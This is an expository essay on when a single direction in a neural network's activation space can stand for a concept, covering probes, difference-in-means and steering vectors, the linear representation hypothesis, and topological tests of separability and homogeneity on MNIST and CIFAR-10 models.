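# When can one vector stand for a concept? Linear separability and homogeneity in neural network representations

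## Concept vectors and the two assumptions behind them

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's representation space that researchers use to stand for a concept people would recognise, such as stripes in a photograph, toxicity in a comment, or the city of Paris. They use it to try to find out whether a trained network tracks the concept, how much the concept affects the output, and whether they can change the output by strengthening or weakening the concept. This takes very little computation if one vector is enough. Whether it is enough depends on how the network arranges the concept internally, and ordinary training does not specifically encourage an arrangement that one vector can capture.

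A network that sorts photographs into classes such as "zebra" and "fire engine" processes each image in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the image, often hundreds or thousands of them, called an *activation*. With these numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in the layer's *latent space*. The activations of photographs of striped things occupy some part of this space, called the *concept region* of "striped". A concept vector for "striped" is an arrow in the same space that ideally points towards this region from wherever the activations of unstriped photographs lie.

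### Computing the vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, with stripes and zebras as their running example. The user collects some photographs of striped things (about thirty were enough in some of their experiments) and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Then the user trains a linear classifier, or *linear probe*, to tell the two sets of activations apart. For an activation h, a standard probe computes

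p(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where training sets the weights w and the offset b. The probability equals one half wherever w · h + b = 0, and the points that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on up. The weight vector w stands at right angles to the hyperplane and points to the side with the concept. This normal is the *concept activation vector*.

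The other common recipe needs no classifier. The *difference in means* is

v = μ₊ − μ₋,

the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. People who work on language models often prefer this one. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to 36 sets of questions, one of which concerns a preference for quick rewards: would the model rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week? Braun gave such questions to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta, once with the impatient answer already filled in and once with the patient one. Each time he recorded the activation at the answer's position, at layer 13 of 32. These activations come from the *residual stream*, the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to. Subtracting the patient activation from the impatient one, and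 averaging over 250 questions, gives a list of 4,096 numbers that is supposed to stand for impatience.

The two recipes are closely related. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) studies probes that come from ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. With equally many examples on both sides and a heavy enough penalty, the ridge probe becomes the difference in means, up to scale. The paper also stresses that every such vector depends on the examples *without* the concept, which the experimenter picks more or less arbitrarily. Comparing striped photographs with random ones will usually give a different vector from comparing them with dotted ones.

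### Detecting, measuring influence, steering

To detect a concept, a researcher computes w · h for a new activation h and checks whether the result is above the threshold. This test gives information about the activation, but not about what the rest of the network does with it.

To get at influence, Kim and colleagues used a derivative. The network gives each possible output a score, the *logit*, before it turns scores into probabilities. Let F_k(h) be the logit for class k as a function of the activation h. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is the rate at which this logit changes when the activation moves a tiny step along the unit vector v:

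S = ∇F_k(h) · v.

Kim and colleagues' summary score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, instead averages the derivative over the activations of the target concept and calls the result logit influence. Kim and colleagues recognized that a random set of photographs also yields a vector and a score. They therefore trained each vector many times (typically 500), using new random images each time, and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from one half.

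*Steering* replaces the tiny step with a real one. While the model runs, the researcher changes the activation at some layer to

h' = h + αv

and lets the later layers carry on from h'. The number α is the steering strength. If v is the difference in means and α is 1, the average activation without the concept lands exactly on the average activation with it (for two clusters of the same Gaussian shape, this is also the shift that optimal transport theory would choose).

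How well did the steering work? Tan and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), proposed a measure that later work has largely kept, including *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). For each question there is a wanted answer y₊ and an unwanted answer y₋. The researcher computes

m(α) = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

at several steering strengths, averages over the test questions, and fits a straight line to the averages. *Steerability* is the slope of that line. Braun used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Since m is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, a slope of 3 means that each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 20. A slope of zero means that the vector does nothing on average, and a negative slope means that it pushes the wrong way.

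The slope is an average, so it can be fairly high even when steering backfires on many questions. Braun therefore also counted those questions separately. The slope also depends on the length of v as well as its direction. Doubling the length of v doubles the steerability, as long as the response stays linear, even though the concept is the same.

### What has to be true

Walker lists two assumptions behind the hope that a concept vector will faithfully represent a concept:

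- **Linear separability.** Some hyperplane has all activations of one concept on one side and all activations of the other on the other side.
- **Homogeneity.** The activations of a concept are alike enough for one vector to capture most of what the concept means.

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) objected that concept-vector methods assume the members of each concept sit in "one easy-to-classify portion of latent space". They wrote that nobody trained the network to have this property, so there is no reason to believe that it holds. Their phrase combines two assumptions that are useful to distinguish. "Easy-to-classify" is separability, and the single "portion" is something like homogeneity.

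Two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls are disjoint. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the hulls share a point, that point is a weighted average of activations with the concept and also of activations without it, so it would have to lie strictly on both sides of any separating hyperplane, which is impossible. If the hulls are disjoint, the perpendicular bisector of the segment between their closest points separates them.

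The test for linear separability can be too strict or too lax. One mislabelled photograph deep in the wrong cluster makes it fail. But with no more than d + 1 points in d dimensions, it succeeds for *any* labelling, unless the points are affinely dependent (three on one line, for example). Braun's 250 pairs make 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, so some hyperplane would separate them even if the labels were random. Researchers therefore measure how accurately a probe classifies activations it was not trained on.

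The result also depends on how the concept is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Someone who had tried only the black and white labels might well have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

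Whether a concept is linearly separable also depends on what it must be separated from. Suppose that a layer encodes water temperature along one direction, from cold through lukewarm to hot. One hyperplane can separate lukewarm from cold, and another can separate lukewarm from hot, but no single hyperplane separates lukewarm from both, because the convex hull of cold and hot together includes the middle. So *pairwise* separability is weaker than *one-against-the-rest* separability, in which a hyperplane separates a concept from all the others pooled and therefore from each of them. Walker restricts the method to pairs of distinct concepts to make the assumption easier to satisfy. This is sensible, but the vector then distinguishes a concept only from the other one in its pair. Kim and colleagues had used both kinds of contrast, comparing one concept with another and also stripes with dots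 and meshes pooled.

Homogeneity is vaguer than separability. Walker asks that a concept's activations "exhibit some homogeneity" but doesn't quantify this or give a test for it. It could mean that the concept region is in one piece, is compact, or does not curve. Walker notes that researchers examine this assumption much less often than separability, and then uses topological tools to study it in a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

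Separability is a relation between two sets, while homogeneity is a property of one, and either can hold without the other. For example, zebras and pinstriped suits might form two distant clusters in latent space, with a hyperplane separating both from everything unstriped. A probe can then detect stripes, but the average striped activation falls in the gap between the clusters, where there may be no striped photographs, and the difference in means points toward that gap. Lukewarm water is the reverse case, because its activations form one tight cluster that no hyperplane separates from the rest.

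### The linear representation hypothesis

Walker equates the separability assumption with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but the phrase usually means more than separability. Its use has grown from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025, according to a count by Lee and colleagues.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three ideas that go by the name "linear representation hypothesis". The subspace idea is that the vector differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and all similar pairs point the same way. The measurement idea is that a linear probe can detect the concept. The intervention idea is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Linear separability alone implies only a version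 of the measurement idea.

Their mathematics shows how the three connect at a language model's last layer. There the model turns the text so far into a vector λ, has another vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are therefore

λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If the word differences for the male–female concept are all positive multiples of one direction γ̄, then γ̄ serves as a probe for every such pair, which is the measurement idea. Adding a vector cλ̄ to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by c times λ̄ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), so λ̄ steers towards "female" if λ̄ · γ̄ is positive. To do this without affecting French-versus-English, λ̄ must also be at right angles to the direction for that concept, and the same holds for every other concept that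 can vary independently of gender. The reading direction γ̄ does not have to meet this condition, so in general γ̄ and λ̄ are different vectors.

Park and colleagues showed that one can convert the first vector, γ̄, into the second, λ̄, with a suitable notion of angle, which they call the causal inner product. In their experiments the conversion is λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the word differences lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering worked as predicted in their examples. After "Long live the", the model's top choice is "king". Adding a male-to-female vector at strength 0.2 changes the top choice to "queen", and at 0.4 "king" is no longer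 in the top five.

This is good evidence about the last layer. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems apply only to that layer, while experimenters mostly find the cleanest separation and the strongest steering in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for that. The theory also initially covered only concepts with a natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to concepts without one, such as whether the output is about an animal.

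People usually state the hypothesis either as the claim that all concepts are linear, which has known counterexamples, or as the claim that some are, which is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose naming the model, layer, concept and data each time, and specifying whether the claim is that the concept becomes readable at that layer or that later layers use it. Only the second claim has implications for steering.

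### Two Gaussian classes

A small calculation shows how the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the difference in means, even when both assumptions look harmless. Let the latent space have two dimensions, and let the activations with and without the concept form two Gaussian clouds of identical shape, with covariance

Σ = diag(9, 1).

Each cloud has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. Let the means differ by

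v = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 2).

The difference in means points up and to the right at 45 degrees. For detection, though, the horizontal coordinate is a poor guide, since the classes differ there by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. Vertically they differ by two. The direction that separates two such clouds with the fewest errors discounts each coordinate by its variance:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (2/9, 2).

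It points almost straight up, at about 84 degrees, so the two vectors are about 39 degrees apart. With the threshold halfway between the means and equally common classes, w classifies about 85 per cent of activations correctly and v about 74 per cent. (Neither gets to 100, since Gaussian clouds always overlap. Strictly speaking these classes are not separable at all, and "best" means least bad.)

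In steering, however, adding v moves the average activation without the concept to the average with it. If the researcher instead pushes along w until the probe's score matches that of an average activation with the concept, the push is (0.24, 2.20), which is about 1.8 short of v horizontally. The probe gives both results the same score, but later layers might respond differently if they use the horizontal coordinate.

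If the shared covariance is spherical, with equal variance in every direction and no correlation, Σ⁻¹ only rescales, so the two vectors point in the same direction. Dividing the horizontal coordinate by 3 makes the covariance in this example spherical. The difference in means and the best separating direction, recomputed in the new coordinates, are then both (2/3, 2), so the angle of 39 degrees depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason. Multiplying the activations by a matrix A also multiplies the displacements between them by A, but a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep giving the same readings. A probe and a steering vector are therefore different kinds of object, even though both may be lists of 4,096 numbers, and equating them requires choosing a notion of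 angle, a choice that usually goes unstated.

How we measure the angle between two concept vectors matters in real models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether the angle between truthfulness probes from two different domains predicts how well one probe works on the other's domain. The ordinary cosine explains 56 per cent of the variation in that performance, while a cosine that weights each direction by the variance of the data explains 98 per cent.

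### A good probe can be a bad lever

The vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that changes it when variance is unequal, and also when concepts overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates overlap with "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model adds (1, 0) to an activation for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". To read "cat" without interference, a probe must be at right angles to the "happy" vector, so (1, −1) works perfectly. But (1, −1) equals two units of "cat" minus one unit of "happy", so steering with it makes the text much more about cats and also less happy.

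Marks and Tegmark raised the same complaint against logistic-regression probes for truth and falsehood in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They proposed using the difference in means instead, with a covariance correction for classification where the covariance is known. This method classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and its directions had more effect on the models' outputs.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a starker example, using probes for continuous quantities. It compares each probe's direction with one found by DAS, a method that optimises interventions on the model directly. In one setting, an ordinary least-squares probe predicted held-out data almost perfectly but had no causal effect. Its direction was 85 to 90 degrees from the DAS direction, so the two were almost unrelated. A ridge probe came within 26 to 29 degrees but predicted less accurately. The Gaussian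 example behaves similarly: a ridge penalty that adds 10 to both variances reduces the angle between the separating direction and the difference in means from 39 degrees to about 15. The analogy is loose because the difference in means may not be the causal direction in a real network.

Probe accuracy can still be a useful guide to steering. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effects of removing three probe directions for capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, even though the first was statistically significant. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are not many, but the results are consistent with the view that a direction is worth trying for steering only if its probe does much better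 than chance, and that it may still fail then.

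## Handwritten digits: both assumptions tested with topology

Walker's paper of December 2024 tests both assumptions on MNIST, a very easy dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network is also small. Two convolutional layers and a pooling layer process the image, a linear layer condenses the result into 64 numbers (the activation), and a final linear layer turns these into ten logits, one per digit. Between layers, a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

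The concepts are the ten digits, and Walker uses only images that the network classifies correctly. Each vector runs from a source digit to a target digit rather than standing for a single digit, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 vectors. The vector from 9 to 4, for example, is meant to capture whatever turns a 9 into a 4.

### Fitting a vector to the boundary

Walker objects to concept activation vectors because many hyperplanes can separate the same two sets of activations about equally well. Their normals point in different directions, so the vector depends partly on the probe's random initialization. In toy examples with two- and three-dimensional data, Walker rotated a trained vector and found that the probe's loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles.

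Walker's replacement, the *concept boundary vector*, depends only on places where the two regions come close to each other. (Concept activation regions, an earlier method, address a different problem: there may be no separating hyperplane at all.) The procedure for finding these places is:

1. For every activation of the target digit, find the nearest activation of the source digit and write down the pair.
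2. Do the same in the other direction, from every source activation to its nearest target activation.
3. Keep a pair from the first list only if its target activation is also the nearest target for some source activation. Filter the second list in the mirror-image way.

Suppose the activations lie on a line, with targets at 1, 2 and 5 and sources at −1 and −4. The first list pairs each target with −1, and the second pairs each source with 1. After filtering, only the pair (1, −1) remains, which is indeed where the two groups face each other. (The pseudocode in the paper goes through the first list twice. This looks like a slip, since anyone who followed it literally would keep every pair on that list.)

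Each surviving pair gives a *boundary normal*, an arrow of length one across the gap:

n = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖.

Walker then fits a vector v to all the boundary normals by minimising |1 − v · n|, using one normal per update for 10,000 updates. In the toy examples, this loss rises much more sharply than the probe's loss when v rotates away from the best direction, so the data determine v more precisely.

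If v has length one, v · n is never more than one, and the average loss is 1 − v · n̄, where n̄ is the average of the normals. This loss is smallest when v points along n̄. So a concept boundary vector is roughly a difference in means, computed only from pairs at the frontier, after scaling each pair's difference to the same length.

### Logit influence

To judge the vectors, Walker uses logit influence. For a class k and a vector v, it is

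LI_k(v) = (1/N) Σ ∇F_k(a₊) · v,

where F_k is the logit for class k, as before, and the sum runs over the N activations of the target digit. In almost all of the 90 cases, the boundary vector raised the target's logit more than the concept activation vector did. It also lowered the source's logit more.

Logit influence is proportional to the length of v, so this comparison is fair only if both vectors have the same length, and Walker does not mention rescaling them. Walker also, oddly, takes the gradient at activations that are already 4s, even though turning a 9 into a 4 starts from a 9. In a deep network, the gradient at the 9s could be quite different.

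In this network it probably is not, because so little comes after the measured layer: at most a ReLU, and then the linear output layer. Suppose that Walker records the activations just after the ReLU. (If it is just before, what follows holds separately for each pattern of positive and negative coordinates.) Then the logit for digit k is

F_k(h) = W_k · h + b_k,

with W_k the output layer's 64 weights for that digit. The gradient is W_k at every point, so it makes no difference whether we average over 4s or 9s, and logit influence is simply W_k · v. That makes it a cleaner measure here than it would be elsewhere. It also means that the experiment can't reveal much about steering in models where dozens of nonlinear layers come after the intervention.

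Walker also compared the vectors by taking actual steps along them, so that their lengths did not matter. Starting from activations of 0s near the boundary, Walker pushed along each kind of vector until the network classified the activation as a 2, then searched for changes to the image that would produce the same push. Pushes along the boundary vector required smaller changes to the image. Walker argues that this vector had not merely overfitted to the relatively few activations used to construct it, because its advantage extends to the whole cluster of 0s, including those far from the boundary. Walker says this "would only be feasible" if the homogeneity assumption held.

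The reply does answer the worry about overfitting, at least for this one pair of digits. But it isn't good evidence of homogeneity. With the linear output layer, the distance that an activation h of a 0 must travel along a unit vector v before the logit for 2 catches up is

t = (F₀(h) − F₂(h)) / ((W₂ − W₀) · v).

The starting point h appears only in the numerator. When we divide the distance along one vector by the distance along another, the numerators cancel, so the ratio is the same for every 0, as long as the model doesn't predict a third digit along the way. A vector that is better for 0s at the boundary is therefore better for all 0s, even if they form five separate clusters.

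Another of Walker's tests is also easier to pass than it looks. If the vectors behave like the word vectors for "king" and "queen", then the vector between digits 1 and 2 plus the vector between digits 2 and 3 should resemble the vector between digits 1 and 3. This worked in most cases, and more often for boundary vectors than for concept activation vectors. But a plain difference in means satisfies the rule exactly, for any three clouds of points whatsoever, since

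(μ₁ − μ₂) + (μ₂ − μ₃) = μ₁ − μ₃.

The boundary vector's better score may therefore reflect its similarity to the difference in means more than how the network encodes digits.

### Components, loops and lifetimes

Both of Walker's tests of the assumptions use *persistent homology*, which describes the shape of a cloud of points at all distance scales. For a given distance t, a line joins any two points that are at most t apart. Three points that are all joined to each other form a filled triangle, four form a filled tetrahedron, and so on. At t = 0, every point is a separate component. As t grows, components merge, and each merger ends one of them. A loop appears when a chain of lines closes around a gap, and it disappears when triangles have filled the gap. The method records the value of t at which each component or loop appears (its birth) and disappears (its death), and the difference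 is its lifetime. H₀ denotes components and H₁ denotes loops, with higher numbers for hollow shells and their higher-dimensional analogues.

*The shape of things to come*, an introduction for biologists, uses the four corners of a square and one distant point as an example. If the square has side 1 and the fifth point is 1.2 from the nearest corner, in line with one of the sides, nothing happens until t = 1. All four sides then appear, merging the corners into one component and creating a loop. At t = 1.2 the distant point joins. At t ≈ 1.41 the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. Three components therefore have lifetime 1, one has lifetime 1.2, and one never dies, while the loop has lifetime 0.41.

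Features with long lifetimes usually reflect the underlying shape, while short-lived ones are mostly noise. In noisy samples from a circle, for example, nearly all the components disappear quickly, but one component and one loop persist to large scales.

The finite H₀ lifetimes in the square example add up to 4.2. This is also the total length of the shortest tree of lines connecting the five points, and *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) proves that the two are always equal. The sum depends on the number of points as well as their shape, because n distinct points have n − 1 finite lifetimes.

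### Boundary complexity

For linear separability, Walker doesn't apply this construction to either digit alone. The measure comes from Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, and it looks at two classes together. A point first gets lines only to points of the *other* class. Points of the same class then get a line between them if they share a neighbour in the other class. The method also adjusts for how densely the points lie in each place. It connects points z_i and z_j of opposite classes when

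‖z_i − z_j‖ ≤ κ √(ρ_i ρ_j),

where ρ_i is the distance from z_i to its k-th nearest point of the other class. Walker sets k to 3 and lets κ grow from 0.1 to 2 in 100 steps. The complexity of the boundary is the sum of the H₀ lifetimes, which Ramamurthy and colleagues compute by adding up the number of components at every step.

If two tight clusters are far apart, every distance from one to the other is about the same, so nearly all the lines appear together when κ is close to 1, and there is essentially only one component. If the classes come close in many places, each place forms its own patch, and the patches take longer to merge, which makes the sum larger. Ramamurthy and colleagues applied the measure to raw MNIST images and got the lowest value, 153, for 0 against 1. The highest values were 1,682 for 4 against 9 and 1,292 for 3 against 5.

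Walker divided the logit influence for each target digit by the largest single gradient found for that target, then compared the result with boundary complexity computed from the network's activations. Influence tended to be lower when the boundary was more complex. This correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level for both kinds of vector, and more strongly so for boundary vectors. Walker concludes that the boundary affects how well a vector can represent the relation between two concepts, and that this is a reason to build vectors from the boundary.

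The significance level is hard to trust because the 90 cases are not independent. Boundary complexity is the same for 4 against 9 as for 9 against 4, so there are only 45 different values. Each digit takes part in 18 of the 90 cases, so an oddity in how the network treats 5s affects a fifth of the data. All the data also comes from one trained network. To be significant at 5 per cent, a correlation must be about 0.21 in size with 90 independent cases, about 0.29 with 45, and about 0.63 if the ten digits are the real unit of observation. A fairer test would shuffle the labels of the ten digits rather than the 90 cases, and would repeat the analysis on several networks trained from different starting points.

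Even if the correlation is real, I think it may be due to similarity between the digits rather than boundary complexity. The pairs with high complexity in the raw images are also the ones people easily confuse. Suppose that a vector v from 9 to 4 mostly encodes whether the top of the digit is open. The weights W₄ are used to distinguish 4s from all nine other digits, and the open top is a small part of what distinguishes them, so W₄ · v is small. A vector from 0 to 4 includes many more of the differences that W₄ responds to. Logit influence would then be lower for similar digits because they differ in fewer ways, and the shape of the boundary need not matter. Comparing pairs whose average activations are equally far apart would help decide between the two explanations.

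In any case, the correlation cannot show what happens when linear separability fails, because here it doesn't fail. The network classifies an image as a 4 only if the logit for 4 is higher than the logit for 9, and Walker kept only the images that it classifies correctly. So

(W₄ − W₉) · h + (b₄ − b₉)

is positive for every 4 in the data and negative for every 9. Setting it to zero gives a hyperplane that separates the two perfectly, and the same argument works for the other 44 pairs. Walker reports that the digits are linearly separable, and notes that this is what one should expect from a network trained to tell them apart. For this layer and this choice of images, it could hardly have been otherwise. What varies from pair to pair is how the activations lie on either side of a hyperplane that always exists.

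### Separation through the layers of a transformer

Layers further from the output have no such guarantee. Walker examines them in a second model, a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Walker took the activation at one special token in each layer and again fitted vectors for the pairs of classes. The fitting losses fell from layer to layer, which Walker takes as evidence that the classes become more linearly separable in later layers.

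This is a natural reading for concept activation vectors, because the probe's loss directly measures how cleanly a hyperplane separates the two classes. Walker also trained classifiers on each layer, and by layer 6 they distinguished the classes with relatively high accuracy.

The boundary vector's loss is harder to interpret. It measures how nearly parallel the boundary normals are, but Walker found that the number of boundary pairs also shrinks through the layers, and a single vector can fit fewer normals more easily. For m random directions in a space with many dimensions, the best single vector has an average cosine similarity of about 1/√m with them, which is 0.1 for a hundred directions and 0.33 for nine. Going from a hundred to nine would therefore lower the average loss from 0.9 to 0.67, even though neither set has any structure. To check for this effect, Walker compared the vectors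 at layers 6 and 11 with vectors fitted to random directions.

Walker calls the shrinking number of pairs "a feature and not a bug", since it reflects the geometry of the boundary. This is plausible, because when two clusters are compact and far apart, many activations in one may share the same nearest neighbour in the other, as in the example with five points on a line, and few pairs remain after the filter. The falling count may therefore be a sign of better separation, but in that case reporting it separately from the loss would be more informative.

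### Euclidicity

To test homogeneity, Walker uses *Euclidicity*, a score for how far the neighbourhood of a point departs from flat space. The score comes from *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales* (von Rohrscheidt and Rieck, 2022). On a large flat sheet of points, those between one and two metres from a central point form a ring, in which persistent homology would find one prominent loop. If the points lay along a line, those at that distance would form two clumps, one on each side. The surface of a doughnut squeezed until its tube closes at one place looks like a sheet almost everywhere, but the points a short distance from the pinch form two rings, one on each side.

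The computation for a point x has these steps:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d of the data around x, the number of independent coordinates they need locally.
2. Collect the neighbours of x whose distance from it is between r and s.
3. Scatter the same number of random points evenly over a flat d-dimensional ring with the same two radii.
4. Compute the births and deaths of topological features for both sets, in the dimension where a flat ring has its central hole.
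5. Match the features of one set with those of the other as well as possible, and take the largest remaining difference in birth or death.
6. Average this difference over many choices of r and s.

A low score means that the neighbourhood looks flat. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck prove that on any smooth surface the score gets arbitrarily close to zero if the samples are dense enough and the radii small enough. On raw MNIST images, 1s had the lowest scores, while 5s had both low and high scores. Images that a small network misclassified averaged 0.39, compared with 0.33 for those it got right, on a scale with a maximum of 1. This gave some reason to think that the score would be related to how well a network handles an input.

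Walker computed Euclidicity for the digit activations, using the 40 nearest neighbours of each point. It was fairly uniform in the interior of each digit's cluster and higher near the boundary. Any solid cluster would probably show this, because the neighbours of a point at the edge of a disc form an arc instead of a ring, so the loop is missing. Walker then compared logit influence with three differences: between the target's interior and boundary scores, between the target's and the source's interior scores, and between their boundary scores.

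Logit influence was generally higher when the difference between source and target was small. Most of these associations were statistically significant, and the strongest was with the difference in interior scores. Walker infers that concept vectors work best when the two regions are "aligned", and more broadly that homogeneity makes a concept easier to capture with a vector.

The statistical problem from the boundary test is worse here. The first quantity depends only on the target digit, so it takes ten values, each repeated for nine sources. The other two are differences between numbers, and there are only ten of those numbers as well. The scores may also be noisy. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck assumed ten intrinsic dimensions for raw MNIST images. If the activations have close to that many, the central hole of a flat ring is nine-dimensional, and enclosing it even once takes at least 20 points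 in exactly the right positions. Forty neighbours are far fewer than the dense sampling in the theorem would need.

I'm more bothered that the strongest result isn't about homogeneity in the sense of Walker's assumption. That assumption concerns one concept, while the difference in interior scores compares two. If the 4s and the 9s have equally crumpled regions, the difference is zero, and the pair counts as well aligned.

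A low score for a single digit also wouldn't show that one vector can stand for it, because Euclidicity is local. Suppose that people who cross their 7s and people who don't produce two separate flat clusters. Each activation's score depends only on its nearest neighbours, which belong to its own cluster, so every score in the interior is low. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck present this as a strength, since their method can handle data made up of several smooth pieces. But one vector may not be enough to represent two pieces, as with toxic comments of different kinds. A circle is also smooth, and by their theorem its points all score close to zero if the samples are dense, but a vector that points to one side of the circle points away from the other. The days of the week present the same difficulty.

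The score can also be high when one vector is enough. If a concept's activations form a small X far from everything else, the crossing point is singular and gets a high score, even though a vector pointing towards the X would represent all of its points well.

Homogeneity is also easier to satisfy at the last layer of a digit classifier. Because the output layer is linear, the activations that the network classifies as 7 form a convex region, which contains every weighted average of its points. The average of all the 7s is therefore classified as a 7, even if it lies in an empty gap between crossed and uncrossed 7s. Adding the difference in means to the average activation for 1s gives exactly this point, so the network classifies the result as a 7 even if no training image produced a similar activation. This isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, because the layers after them can treat activations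 in the gap differently from those on either side.

Applying persistent homology to all the activations of a single digit would be a more direct test. Two separate clusters would appear as two long-lived components, and a circle as a long-lived loop. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) tried something similar with language models, building steering vectors from topological summaries of whole clouds of activations. These vectors changed the models' behaviour, but Guérand and Nguyen write that the method is "not intended to outperform" highly optimised geometric ones.

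## Visual and medical concepts that no hyperplane separates

The concepts in Walker's digit experiment were the network's own output classes, which it was trained to separate. Most concepts that people ask about are not output classes. "Striped" covers tigers and zebras but not lions and cows, and a network that learns to name animals never receives a label for stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, use these four animals to argue that a network can separate all its classes with hyperplanes and still have no hyperplane that separates a concept shared by some of those classes.

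### Four animals in a plane

Suppose that the last hidden layer has only two coordinates. The first, x, is positive for cats and negative for hoofed animals. The second, y, is negative for animals that people usually photograph on the savannah and positive for the others. Tigers then lie around (1, 1), lions around (1, −1), zebras around (−1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). If the output layer uses each animal's centre as its weights, the four logits are

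tiger: x + y, lion: x − y, zebra: −x − y, cow: −x + y.

The tiger logit is largest exactly when x and y are both positive, and the logit for each of the other three animals is largest in its own quadrant. The network classifies all four animals perfectly.

If the concept is "striped", tigers and zebras are the positives. The positives and the negatives both average to (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and steering with it does nothing at any strength.

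A linear probe doesn't do much better. Its score is s(h) = w · h + b. The tiger and zebra scores add up to 2b because the w terms cancel, and so do the lion and cow scores. A perfect probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, so no perfect probe exists. (In terms of convex hulls, the segment from tiger to zebra crosses the segment from lion to cow at the origin.) At best, a line can separate one animal from the other three. The rule x + y > 1, for example, gets tigers, lions and cows right and zebras wrong, for an accuracy of 75 per cent.

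The activation still determines whether the animal has stripes, because x and y have the same sign only for striped animals. A later layer could compute this with four ReLU units, since |x + y| − |x − y| is 2 for tigers and zebras and −2 for lions and cows. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. *FastCAV* (2025), which speeds up the computation of concept activation vectors, still repeats a rule from Kim and colleagues that poor linear separation means the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. By that rule, the network in this example has not sufficiently learned stripes, even though one small extra layer could recover them from the activation.

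### From a hyperplane to a region

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a weaker condition, *concept smoothness*. A latent space encodes a concept if it can be divided into two parts, one where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, such that nearby points in a well-populated area fall in the same part. Examples of the concept can form any number of clusters. Linear separability is the special case in which the two parts meet at a hyperplane.

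To say what "nearby" means, they use a *kernel*, a function that is large for two close points and small for two distant ones. Their usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²),

where γ sets how quickly closeness fades. With N positive examples p₁, …, p_N and N negative examples n₁, …, n_N, the *concept density* at a point h is

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ).

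The value of ρ at an activation h is positive when the examples near h are mostly positive, and negative when they are mostly negative. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier rather than use the sign of ρ alone, which would require comparing every new activation with every example. The classifier gives the examples different weights and drops those that don't affect its boundary. The *concept activation region* is the set of points that this classifier labels positive.

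For the four animals, with one example at each centre and γ = 1, the density works out as

ρ(x, y) = 2 exp(−x² − y² − 2) · sinh(2x) · sinh(2y).

The function sinh has the same sign as its argument, so ρ is positive exactly where x and y have the same sign. The region consists of the tiger and zebra quadrants, and it classifies all four animals correctly.

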